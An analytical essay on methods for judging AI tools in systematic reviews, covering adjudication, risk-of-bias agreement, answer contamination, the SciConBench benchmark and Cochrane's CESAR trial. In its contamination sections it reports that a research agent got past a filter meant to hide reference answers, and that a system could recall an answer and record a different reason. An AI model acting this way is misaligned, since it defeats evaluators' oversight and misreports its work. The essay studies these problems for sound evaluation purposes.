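
In the best-known attempt, the last phase of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses in one issue of Cochrane reviews (12 reviews and 146,276 citations). The original reviewers had included 64 studies, and otto-SR found 114. It wrongly excluded no studies in about three quarters of the reviews. Two people reviewed the discrepancies. In the new meta-analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

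Some of the 50 extra studies could have been published later or included under a looser reading of the criteria. If the original reviewers had overlooked all 50, they would have found only 56% of the eligible studies, which would be alarming for Cochrane.

| Why the original lacks the study | How to check | Was the original wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers missed it | It predates their search and meets the criteria as they applied them to other studies | Yes |
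| It came out later | Compare its publication date with the date of the search | No |
| The system read the criteria more loosely | Look for it in the review's list of excluded studies, with the reason | Not necessarily |

The abstract has no such breakdown, but in its first version, from June 2025, Cao and colleagues reported a median of two extra studies per review "likely missed by the original authors", with the middle half of the reviews ranging from 1 to 6.5. For 12 reviews, those figures imply at least 35 such studies, so the team apparently attributed most of the difference to human reviewers missing studies. In the revised abstract, they give the totals of 114 and 64 without explaining the difference. They may have found other explanations for some of the studies, or just preferred simpler numbers.

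The extra studies were also unevenly spread across the reviews. At least half the reviews gained two or fewer, while at least three gained seven or more. Scattered oversights would probably be spread more evenly. A loose reading of one criterion or several years of new research could add many studies to a single review, though a careless original team would produce the same pattern.

The search can't explain much of the disagreement, because otto-SR starts from the results of a human search. If the team reran the original searches, the original reviewers had probably screened most of the older extra studies.

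The changes in significance are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the migraine review found a difference of −0.40 headache days a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.83 to 0.03. A year later, a new trial finds a difference of −0.60, with a standard error of 0.25. Adding it moves the estimate to −0.49, with an interval from −0.81 to −0.16. The result is now significant, although the original reviewers made no mistake.

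The human check makes it more likely that the 114 studies are eligible, but it may have favoured the system. Cao and colleagues blinded the adjudication at the earlier stages but describe the check on the Cochrane reviews as "dual" without saying whether it was blinded. A reviewer who knows that a powerful new system proposed a borderline study may be quicker to accept it.

### A procedure for settling disagreements

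A team that wanted to explain the 50 extra studies, or any other set of disagreements, could proceed as follows.

1. Freeze both answers before anyone compares them, and record which documents each side used. Otherwise, a dispute can disappear when someone reruns the model. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, ran the same prompt twice on 75 trials and got the same overall rating for only 74.7% of them.

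2. Hide where each answer came from. Someone outside the panel labels the answers A and B at random, puts them in the same format and removes the explanations, since a model's prose is easy to recognize. The adjudicators also guess which answer is the system's. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

3. Go back to the source. Each adjudicator reads the protocol and the trial report and writes down an answer before opening A and B. This limits deference and lets the adjudicator find that both are wrong.

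4. Record a verdict and a cause. The cause might be a misread number, an overlooked passage, an ambiguous rule, a later publication or a document that only one side had.

5. Allow the verdict that both answers are defensible. If the review uses a trial's result for patients who completed treatment, the system uses the result for all patients, and the protocol allows either, choosing a winner would only reveal the adjudicator's preference. The adjudicator should have to quote the ambiguity, though, or this verdict becomes an easy way out of hard cases.

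6. Have at least two people adjudicate independently, and report how often they agreed before they discussed anything.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports*, used a stronger version of the last step. Four people marked which sentences in 50 papers supported a given point in a risk-of-bias assessment, making 13,575 decisions in total. They worked alone, then in two pairs that each resolved their own disagreements. The pairs agreed on 99.4% of the sentences, but almost all sentences were irrelevant, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.73. Comparing pairs shows how much the final answer depends on who is on the panel, which agreement within one pair can't show.

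Having only a small number of disputes is another limit. If adjudicators side with the system in 14 of 20 disputes, the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from 46% to 88%, so the system may be no better than the human team.

### Errors that both sides share

Even perfect adjudicators will get the accuracy wrong if they look only at disagreements, because they will miss the errors that both sides made. Suppose a system and a published review give values for the same 100 data points. They agree on 80, but both are wrong on 4 of those. Of the 20 disputes, the system is right in 14 and the review in 6.

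| | AI system | Published review |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against the review | 80% | 100% |
| After adjudicating the disagreements | 94% | 86% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 82% |

Adjudication corrects most of the unfairness to the system, but both scores are then four points too high, because errors that both sides make count as correct answers. The system makes ten errors, for example, but only six are counted in its score. The gap between the scores is still eight points, so the comparison can show which side is more accurate, but not how far to trust either one.

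If Cao's adjudicators checked only disputed values, otto-SR's extraction accuracy of 93.1% is too high for the same reason.

The remedy is to audit a sample of the agreements as well. If *a* is the share of items on which the two agree, *e* the error rate among those agreements and *r* the share of disputes in which the system is right, then

accuracy = *a* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90. The audit is used to estimate *e*, and a small audit is unreliable. If a checker rereads 20 of the 80 agreements, there is a 31% chance of finding none of the four errors. With 10,000 data points and the same proportions, a checker who rereads 400 of the 8,000 agreements should find about 20 errors. Finding 20 would put *e* between roughly 3% and 7%, and the system's accuracy between about 88% and 92%.

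Random audits of screening work badly because eligible studies are so rare. A checker could read a random 3,000 of the citations that both sides rejected in the Cochrane reproduction, find no eligible studies, and still be unable to rule out about 146 missed ones, more than the 114 that otto-SR found. Reading the records that came closest to acceptance would work better, as would adding a third reader who makes different mistakes. If the third reader disagrees when the first two agree, someone will look at the record again and can catch an error the two share. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, tested GPT-5 in this role alongside two people screening full texts for three orthopaedic reviews.

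Some proposals for saving labour deliberately leave agreements unchecked. In a simple model by Rose and colleagues, two raters assess every trial and a person adjudicates only where they differ. Two people who agree on 81% of trials need 2.19 human assessments per trial, while one person paired with ChatGPT, agreeing on 51%, needs 1.49. But the model measures only effort, not accuracy. A program that chose ratings at random would agree with the person about 37% of the time and require 1.63 human assessments per trial, still fewer than two people need. There is little reason to skip auditing agreements, since checking one in five would raise the number of human assessments per trial with ChatGPT only from 1.49 to 1.59.

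### Ratings that no source settles

Risk of bias is the hardest case, because two people can read the same passage and rate the trial differently. In several studies, researchers have compared language models with Cochrane's published ratings. Most of them report kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Rose and colleagues took one trial from each of 100 sampled Cochrane reviews and used 25 of the trials to choose a prompt. On the other 75, ChatGPT-4o matched Cochrane's overall risk-of-bias rating 50.7% of the time. Chance would produce 37.1%, so kappa is (0.507 − 0.371)/(1 − 0.371), or about 0.22. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* (Taneri, 2025) tested the same model on 84 trials with the newer tool, RoB 2. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* summarizes earlier results. For comparison, *Five methodological considerations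 for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites research on how well experienced reviewers agree with each other on RoB 2.

| Ratings compared | Trials | Kappa, overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and Cochrane, RoB 2 | 157 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane, older tool | 75 | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Cochrane, RoB 2 | 84 | 0.51 (weighted) |
| ChatGPT-4o and itself, older tool | 75 | 0.62 |
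| Experienced reviewers and each other, RoB 2 | Not given | 0.16 |

These results don't show that the model agrees with Cochrane better than experts agree with each other, because the comparisons use different trials and a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In Taneri's study, 60 of the 84 trials also came from a single review of exercise for Parkinson's disease.

In Rose and colleagues' study, ChatGPT was more lenient than Cochrane in 30 of the 37 disagreements. It had seen only the methods section of each trial report, while Cochrane's reviewers could read everything. Under the prompt's rules, a trial was high risk overall if any one domain was high risk, so a high dropout rate reported only in the results could explain such a disagreement. ChatGPT and Cochrane agreed 78.7% of the time on randomization, which authors normally describe in the methods.

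Taneri used different prompts and documents and found a different pattern, with the model stricter than Cochrane in 20 disagreements and more lenient in 14. The two agreed least on selective reporting, with a kappa of 0.20. Reviewers usually judge that domain by comparing the published outcomes with the trial's protocol, which the model didn't have. An adjudicator can settle disagreements like these by giving both sides the same documents.

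Taneri's paper also shows how easily people can lose track of which side they are treating as correct. It reports that the model detected 53% of high-risk trials, but that figure is the share of the model's 40 high-risk ratings that Cochrane agreed with. The paper's table shows that the model rated 21 of Cochrane's 27 high-risk trials as high risk, which is 78%.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Cochrane rated 32 of 40 trials as having a low risk of bias in how they measured outcomes, while a new group of experienced reviewers gave that rating to only 20. The two groups agreed on 67.5% of the trials, so a system that reproduced the new reviewers' judgements perfectly would score 67.5% against Cochrane.

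This makes low scores difficult to explain. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* reports a balanced accuracy (the share of correct ratings within each category, averaged across categories) of 0.57 for ChatGPT-o3 and attributes results like this to a reasoning gap in current models. That may be true, but the score supports it only if independent experts do much better on the same trials with the same documents.

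High scores need the same caution. Taneri cites a study in which two models reached 84.5% and 89.5% accuracy with a modified version of the older tool. Rose and colleagues note that the study's investigators produced the human ratings themselves. People who write both the prompt and the reference ratings will probably build the same interpretation into both. In *From COVID Crisis to ChatGPT*, published by Springer Nature Communities, Rose and colleagues add that some such studies reported excellent agreement and others the opposite, and that researchers generally hadn't fixed their methods in advance.

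The second premise holds for most numbers and for clear questions of eligibility, but only partly for ratings. Adjudicators can still separate the facts behind a rating, such as how many patients dropped out, from the judgement about whether they matter. Once they have settled the facts, they can check whether the system differs from experts more than experts differ from each other on the same trials. They can also check whether the dispute affects the conclusion. Leaving Trial C out of the migraine analysis changes the pooled estimate from −1.29 to −1.20 headache days, so a disagreement about that trial hardly matters. Leaving out Trial B instead changes the estimate to −2.20, so the review should report the results with and without it.

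### When the system knows more than the adjudicator

Otto-SR extracted data more accurately than the human researchers in the same study. It may seem odd for people like them to mark its work, but adjudicating is easier than extracting. The adjudicator has two candidate answers, knows where to look, and can spend longer on each item. Still, adjudicators make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters. In the example with 100 data points, where the system is right in 14 of 20 disputes, the expected scores would be:

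| Adjudicator | AI system | Published review |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 94% | 86% |
| Right in 80% of disputes, whichever side is correct | 92.4% | 87.6% |
| Guesses | 90% | 90% |
| Always sides with the system | 100% | 80% |

Random mistakes by the adjudicator make the AI and human reviews look closer in accuracy than they are. Deferring to the AI makes it look perfect. Deference is the greater danger when the AI knows more than the adjudicator, because its wrong answers may also be more convincing.

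Experimenters can measure both problems by adding disputes with known answers, including some in which the wrong answer is more detailed and better written. Adjudicators who repeatedly choose these wrong answers shouldn't be on the panel.

The right adjudicator also depends on the dispute. Any careful reader can check a standard error against the trial report. A dispute over whether an unusual type of headache counts as migraine needs a neurologist. Sometimes only the trial's investigators know the answer, so someone has to write to them. If a system rejects a trial because of a flaw that no available document mentions, the adjudicator should record that the dispute can't be settled. Crediting the system because it is probably right would assume what the experiment is meant to test.

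A second AI model could judge far more disputes than people can. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to match points in Cochrane's assessments with sentences in the trial reports, which took more than a million decisions. They first tested it on the 50 papers that the two human teams had marked. Its average agreement with the teams (kappa) was 0.71, close to the 0.73 between the teams themselves. Comparing a model judge with people in this way is a good check before using it, but they had chosen a task they expected to be easy for GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that it could decide whether a flaw had distorted a trial.

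A judge that shares the first model's blind spots will confirm its errors. Using a judge from another developer probably helps, but how much is unknown. In *Patient-Specific Implant Design*, a 2026 review in which AI systems did the screening, data extraction and appraisal, two AI adjudicators reread the source text for a sample of the extracted data. They judged the main system correct on 85% to 100% of records, depending on the field. The paper calls this result reassuring but describes it as agreement between independent machine readings of the same text.

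Model judges are safer for choosing what people should check than for deciding who is right. A model can reread every value on which the AI and human reviews agree and flag the doubtful ones. If it flags a correct value, someone loses only a few minutes checking it. People would still have to audit some of the agreed values it didn't flag.

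## Contamination by answers the model has already seen

Adjudicators can tell whether a system's answer is right, but not whether the system worked it out. If the model read the published review in training, or found it on the web during the test, a correct answer is weak evidence that the system can do a review. The argument's third premise is that neither has happened.

### How a system can see the answer

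Suppose Cochrane published the migraine review in June 2025, and experimenters use it to test a system in late 2026. The simplest form of contamination would be that the model's training data included the review. Such contamination doesn't always raise scores. In *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), contamination ranged from 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice tests. It clearly helped models on two of the tests but made little difference on MMLU, the set of exam questions used in the first sandwiching experiment.

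A system with web access can also find the review while it works. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source research agent, on six sets of medical questions. The agent retrieved content that gave away the answer for about a quarter of the questions in one set, taken from Indian medical entrance exams. Restricting the search to scholarly sources doesn't solve the problem. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, found no leaked answers to 100 medical exam questions, but it found them for 78% of questions that came from PubMed articles. PubMed also lists Cochrane reviews, so an agent restricted to such sources could still find the review it is being tested on.

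Many reviews are updates, and an update usually reaches the same conclusion as the earlier version. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared Cochrane reviews from 1998 with their 2002 versions. Of the 254 reviews that had been updated, 23 (9%) had a new conclusion. Among the 137 updates that added studies, the share was 17%. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, which followed reviews from 2010, found a changed conclusion in 8 of 204 updates. So if Cochrane had published an earlier version of the migraine review in 2021, a model trained in 2023 could probably give the 2025 conclusion before anyone had written the 2025 review.

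A review's conclusion also spreads to other documents. *Citation of updated and co-published Cochrane Methodology Reviews* points out that Cochrane sometimes lets reviewers publish the same review in another journal, and that researchers may go on citing an old version after an update. News articles, guidelines and later trial reports may repeat the result in different words, so a filter that looks for the review's title won't catch them.

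### Effects on an oversight experiment

Contamination inflates scores on capability tests, sometimes only slightly. Wang and colleagues found increases of up to 4%. Gemini Deep Research answered 99 of 100 medical exam questions correctly with web search and 97 without, so leaked answers can't have added much to its score. Yet for 60 of the questions, it had visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. This matters much more for studying how people oversee the agent's research than for measuring its score, because the agent may have done little research on those 60 questions.

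Wang and colleagues also recorded which answer Tongyi DeepResearch favoured at each step. In the 39 cases where the agent came across the answer to an exam question of the same type, its tentative answer was right 8% of the time just before and 90% just after. The 8% figure is low partly because they counted steps with no tentative answer as wrong. In one case they describe, the agent abandoned its own reasoning and adopted the answer it had found.

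A review system that remembers the answers makes few of the errors that overseers are supposed to catch, so their detection rate is harder to estimate. Suppose a system working from the evidence makes 60 errors in twelve reviews, and overseers find 30 of them. Their detection rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 63%. If the system remembers most of the answers and makes only six errors, of which overseers find three, the interval runs from 12% to 88%. The written record also becomes misleading. A system can include Trial B because it remembers the trial from the published review, then write down a different reason.

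Planted errors solve the shortage, but they don't help if overseers look for errors with a second AI model that has seen the published review. That model may flag the rejection of Trial B only because the published review included Trial B. The method would then work in the experiment but fail on new research. Overseers with web access could also find the review, so experimenters have to control what overseers can read too.

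### SciConBench

SciConBench provides the most direct measurement of contamination in reviewing. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark in June. It has been updated since, and by October it had 9,214 questions, each based on a Cochrane review. A language model turns the review's stated objective into a question, and the reviewers' conclusion serves as the reference answer. An agent searches the web and writes a one-paragraph conclusion. The main test used only the 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model in that test.

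To score an agent's conclusion, language models split it and the reference into atomic facts, which each state one piece of information. For example, "The drug probably prevents a headache day a month, but the trials were short" contains two. A language model judge labels each of the agent's facts as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. Factual precision is the supported share multiplied by one minus the contradicted share. Factual recall is the share of the reference facts that the agent's conclusion covers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

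Suppose an agent writes 30 facts, of which the review supports 15 and contradicts 3, and covers 4 of the 10 reference facts. Then

precision = 15/30 × (1 − 3/30) = 0.45

recall = 4/10 = 0.40

F1 = 2 × 0.45 × 0.40 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 0.42.

To validate the judge, two doctors labelled 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 69% of the precision labels, a kappa of only 0.52, and on 83% of the recall labels, a kappa of 0.66. The judge, gpt-5.4-mini, agreed with the individual doctors about as well, with average kappas of 0.51 for precision and 0.70 for recall. Jung and colleagues consider it a reliable substitute for the doctors. But they chose its model, prompt and settings by comparing scores on the same labels, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is. The scores are also rough because the doctors themselves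 were uncertain about what counts as support. Comparing one agent under two conditions is safer, because the same judge scores both.

Each agent worked with and without a filter meant to hide the reference review. The filter removes search results that come from Cochrane's websites, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, or were published after the review. It also blocks any web page that contains the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. The team checked 150 outputs by hand and found that the filter had caught every copy of the reference review and 97% of all leaks. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news coverage.

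| Factual F1 | No web access | Web access | Web access with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | Not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| glm-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| gpt-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| gemini-3-pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Every system scored lower with the filter. The sample was large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.037, so the drop for gemini-3-pro could be due to chance. The drop of 0.17 for o3-deep-research is far too large to be due to chance. The developers of glm-5.2 and deepseek-v4-pro haven't published their knowledge cutoffs, so those two models may have seen some of the reviews in training.

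In September 2026, gpt-6.1-sol reached 0.411 with the filter. Six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These tests used a different set of 185 reviews, published from July 2025 onward, so gpt-6.1-sol's improvement on o3-deep-research's 0.337 is only approximate. Some of the newer models may have been trained on the oldest of these reviews.

Agents had instructions not to use Cochrane reviews, but without the filter they sometimes retrieved the reference review anyway. One agent got past an early version of the filter, and the team had to revise it. Jung and colleagues expect to keep revising it as agents find new shortcuts.

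### Whether filtered scores show true ability

Jung and colleagues think the filtered scores better isolate an agent's ability to synthesize evidence. But the filter may also remove sources a human reviewer would use. The blocked word "Cochrane" appears in any trial report that cites an older Cochrane review and any review that used Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. This problem seems limited. The filter blocked at most 7% of the agents' attempts to open a page, and in the hand check about 7% of what it removed was harmless. However, for most systems it acted on 50% to 82% of Google searches.

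Removing sources can also make an agent perform worse. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), six models answered hard search questions, with four attempts at each. They got an average of 26% right with no tools, but only 6% with a search tool from which the researchers had removed every document supporting the answer. SciConBench's filter leaves the original trials in place, so it should do less harm, but gpt-5.1 still scored lower with filtered search than with no web access.

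The reference answer is probably a bigger problem than the filter. A fact that the review neither supports nor contradicts lowers the agent's precision even if it is true. With the filter, 49% of the facts o3-deep-research wrote fell into this group, while the reviews contradicted 6%. Its conclusions contained about 30 facts on average, compared with 10 or 11 in the references. The instructions also asked for gaps in the evidence and suggestions for further research, which a short Cochrane conclusion may leave out. An agent may also find newer trials than the reviewers did. One review in the benchmark, on therapy for insomnia in people with cancer, was published six months after its literature search.

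Nobody knows how a second team of experts would score. Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions for 100 reviews as if an agent had written them, and got an F1 of 0.95. This shows that the scoring method loses little, but it doesn't show how a second team would score, because the submitted conclusions were the answer key. Experts who read the same trials independently would emphasize different outcomes and sometimes disagree. If they scored 0.60, a score of 0.411 would look much better.

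Other results do suggest real weaknesses. With the filter, 73% of o3-deep-research's conclusions contradicted the review at least once. The researchers read 20 logs from various models and found that 18 contained mistakes in combining the evidence, such as invented effect sizes or very uncertain evidence presented as proof that a treatment works. Some agents overstated the evidence even after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. OpenEvidence, a commercial tool for clinicians, scored only 0.522 with no filter.

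Filtered scores can also be too high, because earlier versions of a review may have different titles and get past the filter. Jung and colleagues break the scores down by medical field and type of review, but not by whether an earlier version existed. The drop in o3-deep-research's score is good evidence that leakage matters, but it doesn't measure exactly how much, since the filter removes some legitimate sources and misses some leaks.

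### Remedies

Each remedy blocks some routes and leaves others open.

| Remedy | Review in training data | Review found by search | Earlier versions | Papers and news that repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews newer than the model | Blocked | Open | Open | Open through search |
| Filtered search | Open | Mostly blocked | Partly blocked | Partly blocked |
| Web copy saved before the review | Open | Blocked | Open | Blocked during the test |
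| Changed question | Partly blocked | Partly blocked | Partly blocked | Partly blocked |
| Memory probe | Sometimes detected | Open | Sometimes detected | Sometimes detected |

As early as February 2023, Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues used a date cutoff in *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models* (2023), choosing Cochrane reviews that were new or updated since the models' training. The models could not have seen the latest version of these reviews, but they could have seen an earlier version of the updated ones. Using only first editions would avoid this problem, but the supply is limited. The 268 reviews in SciConBench's main test came out over eleven months, or about 24 a month, including updates. SciConBench's public dashboard now combines a fixed core set, which makes scores comparable over time, with monthly panels of new reviews that recent models are less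 likely to have seen.

Even the first edition of a review mostly summarizes trials the model may have read. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on facts that were less than 90 days old when researchers wrote the question, and every model scored below 2% without tools. Reviews can't be limited to facts that recent because they combine years of research. With no web access, gpt-5.1 scored 0.332 on reviews it couldn't have seen. It is legitimate for a model to know the trials, but an overseer can't check a conclusion that the model reached from memory.

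A search limited to pages from before a certain date can still return later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes and used search engines to look for pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Publishers had updated old pages, sidebars showed recent news, and some pages carried the wrong date. Journal articles change less than web pages, so this kind of leakage may be less common in systematic reviews.

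The ranking of search results can also reveal later events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "October 7" limited to the years before 2022 ranked articles on conflict in the Middle East highly, although the date wasn't associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict until 2023. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using a copy of the web saved before the answer existed, but they didn't test one. For a review, someone would have to save the copy in advance, and it would still contain any earlier version of the review.

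Experimenters can also change the question so that the published answer is no longer correct. In the migraine review, they could exclude trials in which more than a tenth of the patients dropped out. If this removes only Trial B, the correct estimate changes from −1.29 headache days to −2.20, which anyone can calculate from the published data. A system that answers −1.29 has either made a mistake or recalled the review. In *JudgeAgent* (2025), models trained on test questions improved much more on those questions than on extended versions of them. But a system could still remember the screening decisions and extracted numbers for the remaining trials. If the new question brings in other trials, people have to review those themselves, and they have the most to review when no published review has answered the question.

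Some updates to reviews naturally change the conclusion, so a system that relied on the old version would get the answer wrong. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) applies the same idea to factual questions, testing models on facts that changed after their training ended. At the rate French and colleagues found, however, only nine in 100 updates would have a new conclusion.

The simplest way to test whether a model remembers a review is to ask it the review's question with no tools, but a right answer doesn't prove the model has seen the review, because it may know the trials or have guessed. Comparing the model's results on material published before and after its training cutoff is more informative. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for GPT models on programming and mathematics problems, and found that success was related to a problem's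 release date and its popularity on GitHub. For a single review, experimenters could ask for details that nobody could infer, such as the exact confidence interval. A model that correctly gives an interval of −1.71 to −0.86 has almost certainly seen the review, though a model that can't may still remember the conclusion.

The third premise therefore holds only if experimenters work to make it true. They could choose first editions published after the model's training ended and drop any whose details the model can recite. The system and the overseers would search only a filtered or saved copy of the web. Afterwards, someone would check the logs for pages that revealed the answer and exclude the affected reviews. The experiment should therefore start with a few more reviews than it needs.

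## Trials on questions with no published answer

Even if experimenters choose recent reviews and filter the web, a system may still find the published answer. A prospective trial starts before anyone has the answer. Suppose nobody has yet reviewed the migraine drug, and a human team and an AI system begin from the same protocol on the same day. The system can't copy a pooled estimate, because nobody has calculated one. Its developers also can't try 20 prompts and keep the one that scores best, because there are no scores yet.

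Prospective trials begin with no reference standard. The human team's review may contain the same kinds of mistakes as any other, so experts have to adjudicate the differences between it and the model's. These trials are also slow, and the model may be out of date by the time the human team finishes.

### Cochrane's CESAR study

Researchers can save some work by running their experiment inside a review that a team is already doing, which methodologists call a study within a review. One example is TESS, the pilot in which Ahern and colleagues compare student screeners. Cochrane is running another, CESAR, on AI tools. Many reviewers already use such tools without knowing how good they are. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool, and the biggest barrier was too little knowledge of how well each tool performed.

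*Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, the study's protocol by Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), applies the adaptive platform design used in drug trials. A platform trial tests several treatments against one shared control group, drops those that do badly and adds new ones without starting again. CESAR's control is the usual human process, in which two trained researchers independently complete each step. CESAR compares this process with semi-automated and fully automated versions of abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction.

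Developers submitted 48 tools to Cochrane in late 2025. Cochrane chose two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and kept five in reserve. Most of the design details come from *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides by the lead investigator, Gartlehner. The study will include a convenience sample of 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and will last six to eight months. It will assign the tools by block randomization, which keeps group sizes roughly equal. In the slides, Gartlehner discloses holding a position at RTI International, which invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024, and reports no personal relationship with either developer.

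The researchers will measure five things:

- **Accuracy**, mainly sensitivity and precision.
- **Time**, from the start of a task to its verified output, so the total includes the hours people spend checking.
- **Stability**, by running each fully automated task ten times in one day.
- **Usability**, with a standard questionnaire and open questions.
- **Impact of errors**, by classing each error as major, moderate or inconsequential and tracing its effect on the meta-analysis and the certainty rating.

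*What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* (Gartlehner) describes CESAR as the first study that aims to quantify the last of these.

In the migraine review, a tool that wrongly rejects Trial B would have the same sensitivity as one that wrongly rejects Trial C. This measure would distinguish them, because Trial B changes the pooled estimate by almost a day and Trial C barely changes it.

Neither the protocol's abstract nor the slides specify how the researchers set the reference answers. In a public comment on the preprint, Vanessa Bertolucci mentions an "Adjudication and Data Monitoring Committee", so a panel probably settles at least some disagreements. If the human team's decisions were the reference, the control would score 100% by definition, and no tool could beat it.

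Bertolucci's main question was whether the team had set rules in advance for removing tools or would leave removal to the committee. Fixed rules protect against biased decisions, and discretion is hard to audit afterwards. Gartlehner's slides, from a webinar on 27 April 2026 listed in the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026), answer much of the question by giving two numerical limits and stating that a tool is removed from the study if it crosses either one.

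| Measure | Limit for the score itself | Limit for the optimistic end of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Full-text specificity | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity | Below 90% | Below 98% |
| Major extraction errors | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |
| Usability score | Below 57 | Below 75 |

The sensitivity limits come from a survey of what people expect of AI tools. Three quarters of respondents expected sensitivity above the first limit, and a quarter expected it above the second.

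Because the second limit applies to the upper end of the interval, a tool with little data can easily pass. A tool that finds 18 of 20 eligible studies has an interval from 68% to 99%, so it is kept. One that finds 180 of 200 has the same sensitivity but is removed, because its interval ends at about 94%. A decent tool can also be removed early through bad luck. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% has a 7% chance of finding seven or fewer of the first ten eligible studies, which puts it below 80%. Each further interim analysis adds another chance of removing a tool by mistake. Drug trials often use O'Brien-Fleming bounds, an example Bertolucci gives, to require stronger evidence at early analyses.

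Cochrane planned interim analyses for the middle of 2026. In its methods report of 16 September (Cochrane, 2026), it still expected findings later in the year. No results were out by early December.

### What CESAR can show about oversight

The most useful comparison for oversight is between the fully automated and semi-automated versions of a task. If a tool alone finds 85 of 100 eligible studies, and the same tool with human help finds 94, people have made up for nine of its 15 misses. But the people in CESAR are Cochrane authors, so the result would be little evidence about overseers who know less than the system.

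Every review in CESAR is an update, and a tool's underlying model may have been trained on the earlier version. This matters less for screening new records than it would for writing a conclusion, because updates rarely change the conclusion. A bigger problem may be that many updates add no studies, as was true of 117 of the 254 in French and colleagues' sample. Such an update has no new eligible studies from which to calculate a tool's sensitivity.

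CESAR also tests three tasks separately, so a tool could pass them all while the finished review still missed a trial that the search never found. Developers may also change their tools during the study. If a developer replaced the model in month four, the final score would average results from two different products. Ten runs in one day wouldn't detect this change, because they only measure how much a tool's answers vary at random.

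### Other prospective trials

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial that has already finished. In six ongoing reviews, the trial compared data extraction by Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced which answer then judged the results.

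The methods agreed on 77.2% of 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate (91.0%, against 89.0% for people alone) and made about as many major errors (2.5%, against 2.7%). It also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missing data was the most common error in both methods. The trial didn't compare these results with Claude working alone, so it can't show how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught.

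Sensitivity was 89.4% with AI and 86.5% without. Both are below 90%, the threshold below which CESAR would drop a tool. If CESAR measures sensitivity in the same way, its human control could also fall below that threshold. A tool can therefore fall short of what people expect and still be better than the usual process.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a protocol from June 2026, describes a similar comparison on 100 Canadian trials in children. Two people will extract and verify the data by hand, while another two will use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and verify its output. An adjudicator will check only the answers on which the teams differ, so errors they share will go unnoticed. The researchers will also repeat some extractions after a week and a month, which could reveal changes that CESAR's one-day test would miss.

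An exercise by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, came closer to comparing whole reviews. In 2024, two researchers separately reviewed how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They had the same brief and eligibility criteria, but only one used AI tools. According to the team's report, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, the AI-assisted review took 23% less time.

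PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025) reports that officials thought the first human draft was stronger than the AI-assisted one, which took 27.5 hours to revise, compared with 18.25 for the human draft. The two reviews cited 38 sources between them and had only four in common, but two of the three conclusions in each were similar. Because only one researcher worked on each review, it is impossible to tell whether AI caused the differences. Two people working without AI might have disagreed just as much.

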